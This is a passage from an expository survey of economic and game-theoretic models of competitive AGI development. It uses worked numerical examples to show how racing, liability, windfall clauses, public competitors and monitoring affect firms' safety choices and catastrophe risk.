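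Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that firms do this because others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 300, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. A firm that builds AGI expects to gain 60 from the prize and lose 120 from disaster, so it would rather nobody built it. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, staying out gives the firm an expected loss of 120. If joining gives it an even chance of winning and leaves the risk unchanged, its expected loss falls to 90, so it joins if joining costs less than 30.

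Doubling the loss from a disaster to 600 wouldn't change this gain of 30, because the firm faces the same risk either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues the same about the timing of AGI deployment: the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so its size cancels out and does not deter anyone from racing.

The argument is weaker if joining makes a disaster more likely. Suppose joining raises the risk from 40% to 45%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 300, the firm still gains 12.5 by joining, before its research costs. If the loss would be 600, joining leaves the firm 2.5 worse off, so it stays out. A firm that believes its entry adds little to the danger is therefore much harder to deter than one that feels responsible for the risk. Some of the added risk also falls on others, and Gan measures this externality separately from the pressure of the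 contest.

The size of a potential disaster also affects how much safety a firm chooses once it is in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster lowers enmity because a rival's safe victory looks better by comparison, so teams take more precautions.

### More resources, fewer firms and a cautious entrant

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. Firms can spend these resources on safety as well as speed, so the effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on how they divide them. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may make AI safer when there are fewer firms, because developers can spend more on safety while they continue to improve their technology. The effect on risk reverses at the critical market size, which implies that when there are too many firms, extra resources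 make AGI more dangerous as well as faster to arrive.

Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few developers. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The paper finds that consolidation and regulation of resources can improve welfare in some environments, but not that every merger or subsidy would help.

A firm may also benefit from a convincing commitment to slow down. Its rivals should then feel less pressure to hurry and slow down too, which makes the race safer and can leave every firm better off. Rivals must be able to check the commitment, or they would have no reason to change. In the earlier market where firms chose how much to produce, by contrast, an owner wanted an aggressive manager because rivals would then produce less.

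The same reasoning may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. Bueno de Mesquita argues that common rules can reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety, so a firm may support them out of self-interest.

The paper also suggests a role for a government-backed project that puts safety before speed. Such a project could offer a safer way to develop AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. However, it would also add a competitor, which makes the race riskier in this model. The project would have to remain cautious enough to outweigh that effect.

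### How customers and liability can reward safety

Competition can also push firms to take more care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a large language model to several firms, which use it to serve customers. For example, a travel agency might use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency may be fined or lose its good reputation. The provider and the firms can each pay for more safety training to make such mistakes rarer.

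A safer model lowers an agency's costs, so the agency can serve more customers, including some taken from its rivals. Because each agency ignores the profit its rivals lose, competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Suppose the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and the firms do some of their own safety training. Two firms would then each use about 15% more data for their models than would be best for the industry, and five firms would each use about 53% more.

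With five firms, each still has about 17% less safety data than it would with two. More competition lowers a firm's sales and profits, so it has less reason to invest. So although Tsoy finds that competition leads firms to invest more than the industry would choose, adding competitors doesn't always make each firm's product safer.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because the training benefits every firm, but bargaining over access fees gives the provider only part of the gain. Its return grows with the number of firms it serves, and with enough firms it may do so much safety training that the firms do none. Serving many firms can therefore improve safety even when each firm invests less.

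Fines for accidents increase the incentive to invest, though they reduce profits. Subsidies increase investment and profits but cost the government money. Minimum safety standards can also raise investment, but if they are too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

Liability can also discourage early deployment. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm earns a profit of 1 from a safe AI, while consumers gain C. An unsafe AI causes total harm of D. For a single firm, private and public incentives match if its liability is

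D ÷ (1 + C)

Suppose a firm gains 1 from deploying an AI, consumers gain 4, and an unsafe AI causes harm of 100. The firm receives a fifth of the benefits, so it should be liable for a fifth of the harm, or 20. Liability for all 100 would make it too cautious. Even with the correct liability, competing firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of moving first. Liability would then have to be combined with direct regulation or a smaller first-mover advantage.

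Tsoy's results differ from those of the race models mainly because of who is harmed by unsafe AI and when. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors, which hurt the firm that uses the AI model. More safety training makes that firm a stronger competitor. In the race models, precautions slow a developer down or weaken its technology, and a disaster harms its rivals as well. The disaster may also be the first clear sign that the developer was careless. In that case, customers would find out too late to switch, and a court could not collect more in damages than the company is worth.

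Tsoy also assumes that no firm can use its access to the language model to drive the others out of the market, whereas races for AGI matter largely because the winner might do that. The competing firms in his main model use AI, and the company that builds the language model has no competitor. His result is therefore better evidence about firms that use AI, such as travel agencies with chatbots, than about rival AGI developers.

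One AI company can face both kinds of incentive. It may train its chatbot carefully to avoid offensive answers, because customers notice them and complain, but do too little to prevent a catastrophe that no customer has ever seen. Better performance on everyday safety would then be weak evidence that the company is also careful about the risks studied in race models.

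## Whether a developer with a public purpose makes the race safer

Some developers join the race because they think it is dangerous. They expect a company or laboratory that wants public benefit to do less harm at the front than whoever would otherwise be there. Their argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever this developer does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the risk by winning, by setting an example or by doing safety research.
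3. Its entry speeds up the other developers only a little.

### The case for a careful entrant

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement of this case by a developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies mainly on the research part of the second premise. It expects many of the worst safety problems to appear only in systems near human level, and it argues that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are dangerous, researchers will probably need access to them to prove it. A careful group far behind the frontier could not do this research.

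Anthropic expects rapid AI progress and thinks it has to prepare for it, even though it might prefer a transition that took centuries. It also admits that safety-motivated research could speed up dangerous technology. To limit this risk, it generally kept its capability research private, and it did not release the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

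The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage, apparently written by the company, that calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. kouteiheika objects that the real danger is the rich and powerful monopolising the technology. A developer could build a perfectly safe AI and still do little for the public if only they controlled it.

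In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Samin rejects the first premise. He argues that companies could not go on developing AGI if the public knew what many people on that forum know about the risk. He thinks that persuading a fairly small group and supporting policies that weaken the incentive to race may be enough.

The argument can work even if the premise isn't certain, but the more doubtful the premise is, the more the careful developer has to reduce the risk. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving without this developer and would then carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 45%. If the developer's entry makes AGI certain, it has to bring the risk of that AGI below 45% to reduce the overall risk. If AGI had only a 50% chance of arriving without it, the developer would have to bring the risk below 25%.

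Each developer can be right that the others would keep building AGI without it, even though AGI is inevitable only because they all reason this way. Samin's proposal is meant for all developers together, while the argument for a careful developer joining the race assumes that the others' choices are fixed.

Anthropic considered the possibility that nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, it would gather the evidence and alert the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. But it warned that the situation might look safe until very powerful systems existed. A company that relies on this plan has to recognise the danger from late and ambiguous evidence, then act against the wishes of its investors.

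### Why competing labs go so fast

The other two premises depend on how rivals respond, which Gan's model can illustrate. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' future profits. Otherwise, each lab keeps its own business, and one lab also wins a prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

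Gan adds up the monthly danger into a cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a 75% chance. Delay lengthens exposure to existing systems, but in the baseline the extra time for safety research matters more, so delay reduces H.

A lab slows down only if another month of delay would reduce H by at least a minimum amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. A hurdle of 1% means a fall of 0.01 in H. Waiting a month for its profits adds 0.25% to a lab's hurdle, and the worse odds of winning the prize add 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. Slowing down makes all three labs safer, but the lab counts only its own third of the benefit, so its hurdle is three times as high, or about 8.3%.

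The neglected two-thirds is the hazard externality. A common rule would remove it by requiring all the labs to use the research share that maximises their joint payoff. The rule would also end the contest for the prize, because no lab could get ahead of the others by choosing a different share.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
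| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If every lab also raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk under a common rule would fall to 4.1%.

The effects of the contest and the externality multiply. The contest makes a lab's loss from delay eleven times as large, and the externality triples the hurdle. The share of the risk that each explains therefore depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality lowers the risk by only 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

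The 75% and the 18 months are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead, a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8%, and the contest would account for 44% of the gap on average. If it were below about 12%, labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5% to 10%, although the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff.

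The 69-month figure also depends on labs being willing to wait almost as long as necessary. If a common rule could delay AGI by at most a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47%.

### One careful lab and two that race

The table gives Gan's results for when one of the three labs slows down alone. The careful lab's chance of winning the prize is calculated from his formulas.

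| Careful lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Careful lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 1% |

If only one lab adopts the pace set by the common rule, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound every lab, and it gives up almost any chance of winning. A lab that wants to win in order to make AGI safe has to accept most of the speed that makes the race dangerous.

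The two rivals slow down because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so each has less to gain from speed and more to lose in a catastrophe. But they would not react if the careful lab slowed only slightly, and if four labs were competing for the same prize, the others would speed up a little.

The table compares a careful lab with a racing lab in the same place, but a new entrant may instead add to the number of labs. In a version of Gan's model where every lab brings its own hazard, two racing labs would each put about 34% into research, and the risk would be about 56%. A third lab raises the risk to 75% if it races and to about 57% if it follows the pace of the common rule. In this model, a careful lab lowers the risk only if it replaces a lab that would have raced, perhaps by hiring its researchers or attracting its investors.

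This is a serious problem for the third premise, because a lab that keeps pace with the frontier speeds up its rivals and one that does not has little influence on them. The argument could still hold on the second premise if the lab's safety research helped everyone. Gan calculates that with three racing labs, the risk is 59% if each month of safety research produces 1.5 times the baseline amount of knowledge, and 44% if it produces twice the baseline. A third racing lab would therefore have to make safety research at every lab somewhere between 1.5 and 2 times as productive to offset the risk added by its own entry. That would be a remarkable achievement for one lab, but it is not obviously impossible while the field is young.

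A careful developer may improve safety less than it hopes by winning, even if it has the best technology. In the enmity model with public capabilities, the leader's lead and the second team's enmity limit how careful the leader can be, whatever its own enmity. If the leader exceeded that limit out of concern for the public, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake it.

### When caution sets no example

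A single developer has even less scope for restraint in Polborn's model, where players loosen their safety limits to match their least careful rival. In any equilibrium where players choose definite limits, they all choose the same ones, even if they value victory very differently.

This follows from assuming that the least careful player alone determines the risk and that looser limits have no downside. The first assumption makes sense if there is a single unknown threshold, as there was when Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Whether the atmosphere could burn was a fixed fact, so a second bomb of the same size would have added little danger.

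Suppose each of three labs has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all three chances depend on the same unknown fact about AI, the total risk is 10%, and making one lab perfectly safe leaves it at 10%. If the labs' failures are independent, the total risk is 27%, and making one lab perfectly safe lowers it to 19%. Each lab also adds to the hazard separately in Gan's model, which is why labs can move at different speeds and one lab's restraint reduces the risk somewhat. Labs that use very similar methods may be closer to Polborn's case, where the risk is shared.

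The second assumption seems less realistic for AI, because stronger systems usually need more chips and researchers as well as fewer restrictions. Polborn argues that if players had to pay for strength, those who valued victory about equally would still match one another, but a player who valued it much less might choose a safer level. The players who valued victory more would still determine the risk.

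Adding a player can slightly reduce the danger in this model. In the earlier example with two players and a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, a third player would lower the chance to about 6.1%. But this happens only if the new player's limits are as loose as everyone else's. If it keeps very strict limits, it is too weak to change how the other two behave.

### Rules that bind every lab

If restraint by one lab achieves little, the alternative is to change every lab's incentives. Gan's ideal form of open source slows labs as much as a common rule does. Average research falls to 0.06% of computing power, compared with 0.33% if only the contest disappears. Open source also removes the hazard externality, because all labs share a single frontier. One lab's extra research brings AGI closer for everyone and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion.

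This result does not necessarily count against Anthropic's decision to keep its capability research private, because Gan assumes that everyone publishes. A lab that published alone would give its findings to its rivals and receive nothing in return, and those rivals could still win the prize through their private research. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would benefit from anything that domestic labs published.

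Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which AI companies accept safety controls and audits. The Accord does not limit speed, so each lab still gains as much by getting ahead. Audits might lead the labs to do more safety research. If all three raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would put the remaining 75% into capability research and nothing into serving customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule, it would be 4.1%.

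Audits might also make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk to 63% if the labs did not change their speed. But they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Gan finds that faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit across the improvements he considers. The model does not cover how well auditors would detect problems, and the Accord might do more good than these figures imply if auditors stopped a dangerous release.

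A promise to follow the slower common pace would not hold by itself, because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. Someone would have to check every lab's research and enforce the limit. Governments would also have to decide how such an agreement fits with competition law, under which cooperation between rivals is normally suspect. Gan suggests that governments distinguish rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

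### A publicly owned competitor

A government could also put a developer with a different goal into the race. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) analyses a winner-take-all research race between two firms that cannot learn from each other's work. Two private firms invest too much, as in Loury's patent race. If one firm is public, both invest less, so the discovery comes later, but society is better off.

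The earlier example of a patent race in which firms pay each year illustrates this, if the discovery is worth 100 to society as well as to the winner. A public firm maximises the value of the discovery minus both firms' costs, so it gains nothing from beating its rival to the discovery.

| Firms in the race | Each private firm spends per year | Public firm spends per year | Expected months to discovery | Expected value after costs |
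|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two private | 12.9 | None | 16.7 | 56.2 |
| One private, one public | 10.5 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 60.8 |
| Two private, one public | 15.2 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 58.8 |

The second row matches the findings of Delbono and Denicolò. The private firm spends less because its rival is less likely to make the discovery soon. If the firms paid for all their research up front, the private firm would spend only slightly less, 12.1 instead of 12.3, while the public firm would spend 2.0. Most of the saving would then come from the public firm's lower spending.

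In the third row, the public firm joins two private firms instead of replacing one of them. Society still gains 2.6 compared with having two private firms, but the private firms spend more and the discovery comes sooner. Earlier discovery is good for a new medicine, but if a technology might cause a catastrophe by arriving too early, the harm from the faster pace could easily outweigh that gain. A government that wants to slow an AI race therefore has more reason to take over an existing lab than to found another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's proposal for a cautious public project faces the same difficulty.

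The example assumes that the public firm cares about everyone in the society and has no rivals abroad. In practice, the firm might not keep the goal that the government gave it, because its managers might prefer prestige to restraint. A government that regards foreign AI as a threat might also want to win the race.

### A promise to give the winnings away

A windfall clause, the promise to donate part of any extreme profits, leaves the developers' goals alone and narrows the gap between winning and losing. Bova and colleagues add one to the enmity model. A developer pledges a share w of the prize. Its donation enmity, d, measures how bad it considers the donation, from as good as keeping the money (0) to as bad as a disaster (1). The developers then behave as though their enmity, e, had changed to

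e × (1 − w) ÷ (1 − w × d)

The winner keeps less for itself, and everyone receives whatever satisfaction the donation brings.

Bova and colleagues work through a race between two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. If the donation enmity is 0.4 and the firms know one another's capabilities once the race begins, their formulas give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
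|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 15% | 0.575 |
| All | 0% | 0.600 |

A firm that joins this clause is slightly worse off if it pledges half the prize, but better off if it pledges all of it. The firm benefits from a full pledge because losing is then no worse than winning, and both firms choose total safety. It would stop benefiting if the donation enmity exceeded about 0.42.

That limit equals 1 minus the firm's expected payoff without a clause, so it rises as the race becomes more dangerous. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the limit is about 0.97. A firm would then accept almost any use of the money that it considered better than a disaster.

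The developers can also sign once they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader has a safety level of 0.6, and both firms have an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4. A pledge of about 53% is enough to make total safety possible. The leader's payoff rises from 0.6 to about 0.79, and its rival's from 0.3 to about 0.55. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that sign early would seldom want to abandon the clause once they learn their positions, though the leader may want to renegotiate a smaller pledge. A leader that can already win with total safety gains nothing by signing.

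The clause takes effect only after every competitor joins. This protects a firm from giving away its profits while its rivals keep theirs, but it also lets any single firm block the arrangement.

Gan calculates the effect of a smaller prize, though he does not model a windfall clause. If the prize shrank by two-thirds and the contest stayed equally sensitive to a head start, the labs would cut their research share from 50% to 8.4%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. A windfall clause that gave away two-thirds of the prize would have the same effect on labs that placed no value on the donation. It would slow them down without setting a speed limit, because they would gain less by finishing first.

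These results assume that firms want the money. A developer that only wants to win could sign the clause and keep cutting safety, because giving away the profits would not make second place any more acceptable. If it had to break even, the pledge would reduce how much research it could afford, much as a tax on the prize would. If its budget were already committed, it would not have to cut its research.

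## When profit-seeking rivals would stop or delay

Even without a rule or contract, firms that want only profit have some reason to stop, since a disaster would end their profits too. But each firm's decision also depends on what it expects its rival to do. A race is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer does best to race whatever the other does, although both would rather that neither raced. Someone then has to enforce any agreement to stop, because each side would gain by breaking it. If each developer would stop as long as the other did, the race is a coordination problem, and each side mainly needs to be convinced that the other will stop.

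### Two firms that stop for good

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Each firm earns a continuing profit that rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on the leader's level. Once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. The model suits a danger that lies at some unknown level of technology and does no harm until a firm reaches it.

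A firm that advances a little further raises its profit by some percentage but also raises the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all of it. If its rival stands still, the firm gains by advancing as long as the percentage increase is larger than that added chance. Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to set two limits on how far the leader goes. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting level, and they call this firm a monopolist. The upper limit is where a firm tied with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too.

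The upper limit holds because each firm can see what the other does. At that level, a firm can stop without either firm promising anything, because it knows its rival will notice and then have nothing to gain by going on alone. The lower limit depends on an assumption that a more advanced rival makes a firm's own progress more valuable in percentage terms.

For example, suppose the industry's total profit is fixed and each firm's share follows a logit rule:

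share = e^(0.2 × own level) ÷ (e^(0.2 × own level) + e^(0.2 × rival's level))

A lead of five levels brings 73% of the profit. Suppose also that the hazard is 0.01 times the leader's level. Fudenberg and Koh use the same rule for dividing the profit, but the hazard formula and the numbers here are invented for illustration.

When the firms are equally advanced, further progress raises a firm's profit by 10% per level, which the hazard matches at level 10. Against a rival stuck at zero, the gain is 0.2 ÷ (e^(0.2 × level) + 1), which falls to the hazard at about level 5.2. The leader therefore stops somewhere between levels 5.2 and 10. The chance of a disaster by the time it stops is 1 − e^(−0.005 × level²), or about 13% at level 5.2 and 39% at level 10.

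In this example, both firms continue to level 10. If one stopped at 5, the other would continue to about 7.5 and take 62% of the profit, so each prefers to wait for the other to stop. The two profit-seeking firms accept a 39% chance of disaster for no gain, because they share the profit equally at level 10, just as they did at zero. If they discount future profit at 10% per unit of time, the race reduces the value of each firm's share by a little over a fifth.

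Firms with more profit to protect stop sooner. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers production costs and the firms compete on quantity. If customers would pay at most five times the initial unit cost, the leader stops between levels 0.51 and 0.59. By the same formulas, if they would pay up to eight times that cost, it stops at about 0.11 or 0.12. The firms already earn large margins in the second case, so cutting costs further adds a smaller percentage to their profit.

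These results change if the danger remains after the firms stop. A system already running might keep creating the same risk every year. Stopping then avoids only the added risk from further progress, so a severe but constant risk does not slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a higher background risk can even prolong the race, because the firms have less future profit to protect.

### Slow news and a rival that might never stop

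If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. When news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, but when it is fast, they always stop eventually. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so they may go beyond the upper limit, but the faster the news, the less they overshoot it on average.

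Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's own profit by 50% and lowers its rival's by 25%, both as continuous rates, and the firms discount future profit at 30% a year. If they keep racing, disaster will come after a year on average. Each firm would stop immediately if it knew the other would. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing forever is an equilibrium only if each firm takes at least five years on average to learn that the other has stopped. Very poor monitoring could therefore be enough for two firms that knew each other to be profit-seeking.

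Distrust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A win maximiser with a committed budget would also never stop, so such a rival need not be irrational. A firm can suspect that its rival will never stop even if the rival wants only profit.

The firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the firms above to show how confident each firm must be that the other is willing to stop.

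| Average time before a firm learns of its rival's stop | Belief needed to stop together | Belief needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 19% | 47% |
| One year | 25% | 29% |
| Six months | 34% | 20% |
| None | Cannot stop together | 11% |

If the firms' belief is below both figures in a given row, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by stopping first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But faster news also makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to carry on briefly while it checks that the other has really stopped.

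Suppose each firm thinks there is a 22% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes two years to reach the other firm, they can stop on an agreed date. If it takes one year, they are certain to race until disaster. If it takes six months, that outcome is no longer certain, because a firm would gain by stopping first if it expected a willing rival to keep racing until the news arrived. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm when trust is low, although in this example stopping is possible at all four speeds of news if each firm puts the chance above 34%.

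### Firms that can pause and resume

A company that stops training new models can usually start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety level, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm is above the safety level, even if it has paused. The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing together only as fast as safety does.

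If α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it and g the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, two limits matter:

pacing can last if the hazard is at least (1 − g) × (α − β)

racing can last if the hazard is at most (1 − g) × α

These limits are 12.5% and 25% a year with the same profit rates as before, safety at half of full speed and a constant hazard above the safety level. They apply when firms respond only to their current positions and the safety level.

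If the hazard is below 12.5%, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so neither wants to slow down. Between 12.5% and 25%, the firms face a coordination problem, because both earn more when both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns only about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, but even a small loss deters a firm that cares only about profit. Above 25%, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

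Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm then makes less extra progress by racing instead. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits would fall to 5% and 10%.

Firms could also lose the chance to pace by starting to cooperate too late. With a hazard of 20% and safety advancing at half speed, two firms that start at the safety level can pace indefinitely. If they start so far above it that safety would need more than about 15 months to catch up, they lose too much by waiting and keep racing.

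Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's newest models stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm can use that time to race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The table shows the longest such delay at which pacing can last, for the same firms with safety at half speed.

| Hazard above the safety level, per year | Longest delay before deployment |
|---|---|
| 10% | Pacing cannot last |
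| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

If the hazard is 13% and models stay hidden for six months, both firms would still be better off if both paced than if both raced, but each would race if it expected the other to pace. Secrecy thus turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems. However, openness doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is an equilibrium regardless of how long models stay hidden.

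This version of the model also assumes that a system creates profit and danger only after deployment. If a system developed in secret could cause a disaster before then, that danger might make cheating less attractive to the firm or expose the rival to a risk it could not see.

### Would each developer race whatever the other did?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Hassabis's answer fits a coordination problem, while Amodei's concern about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma better, though it could also come from distrust. Neither statement is strong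 evidence of what the companies would do, since it is easy to support a pause that seems unlikely.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a simple model for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. A cautious country has a chance x of beating an accelerating one, where x is below a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

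(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a coordination problem if the left side is smaller than c. Despite the report's title, then, its model allows both. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so the left side is 20. The table shows what one country expects.

| Shared cost | Both are cautious | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
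| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but when the cost is 30, it accelerates only if it expects its rival to. In both rows, a country does better by accelerating if its rival does, because the rival has already imposed the shared cost. This assumes the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If the second country to accelerate added more than 20 to the cost, it would do better to stay cautious even if its rival accelerated.

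They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If both promise to be cautious but will accelerate permanently once either cheats, caution can last even in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 10, and the same income in every round before AGI whatever they choose, neither country gains by cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below 50%. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has cheated and respond. Better monitoring shortens the round, so a cheat has less time to win before the other side reacts.

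In this model, one country is certain to build AGI. The case for a coordination problem is stronger if a pause means nobody builds it. Suppose two racing firms are equally likely to win, the risk of disaster is the same whether one or both race, and a firm receives nothing if both pause or if its rival wins safely. The expected payoff to a firm that builds AGI alone is the prize times the probability of safety, minus the loss from a disaster times the probability of disaster. If this is negative, the firm will not break a mutual pause.

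| Loss from disaster compared with the prize | Both prefer racing to a pause | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the prize | Risk below 50% | 50% to 67% | Above 67% |
| Equal to the prize | Below 33% | 33% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 9 times the prize | Below 5% | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 99 times the prize | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 1% | Above 1% |

Someone who thinks human extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good would call the race a coordination problem at any risk above 10%. That judgment seems reasonable for a person or a government. But a firm that wants only profit can lose no more than its future profit. If its existing business is worth half as much as the AGI prize, the race becomes a coordination problem only when the risk exceeds 67%. So the argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma is much stronger for developers that care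 about people's lives than for those that care only about profit.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, and waiting gives them time to make it safer. If V is the value of AGI, S the follower's share of it, π the chance that it is safe, D the harm from a disaster and I the cost of deployment, the two states expect

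leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected harm, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. It also canceled out for a firm that faced the same risk whether or not it joined the race.

Suppose AGI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10, a disaster causes harm of 100, and the follower gets a tenth of the value. A state would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than 15.6, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 41.7. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where each state hurries to deploy at an expected loss. Firms do the same in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues when the market is crowded enough. If the harm doubles to 200, the lower threshold stays at 15.6 and the upper one rises to 69.4, so a worse catastrophe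 makes the region larger.

Tan argues that a smaller disaster would not serve as a warning either, because the winner would still take nearly everything. States would wait longer if the follower's share were larger or if the leader bore more of the harm. In this example, raising the follower's share from 10% to 30% would double the value at which a state prefers to lead, to about 31.

The harm does not cancel out if the alternative is that neither state deploys. If AGI is worth 30 in the example, the leader expects to lose 8.4 and the follower 17.6, but both would lose nothing if neither deployed. Deployment by definition brings an expected loss throughout the suicide region, so a state confident that its rival would wait would have no reason to deploy. A mutual decision never to deploy would therefore be an equilibrium there, if such a decision were possible. The region looks more like a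 severe coordination problem than a situation where states have to race.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result from Tan because their firms can respond to each other. When one firm reaches the upper limit and stops, its rival stops too. Stopping therefore removes the danger, so the size of the danger matters to the firm's decision. If the rival would continue anyway, as Tan's states expect, stopping first achieves much less.

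### How a taste for winning changes the answer

One way to add a taste for winning to the model in *Racing to Ruin* is to assume that a developer values a lead as though it had twice the usual effect on the developer's share of the profit. This raises the sensitivity in the earlier logit example from 0.2 to 0.4. The upper limit doubles from level 10 to level 20. The lower limit falls slightly, from 5.2 to 4.9, because a developer far ahead of a rival that isn't advancing soon has almost everything it could win.

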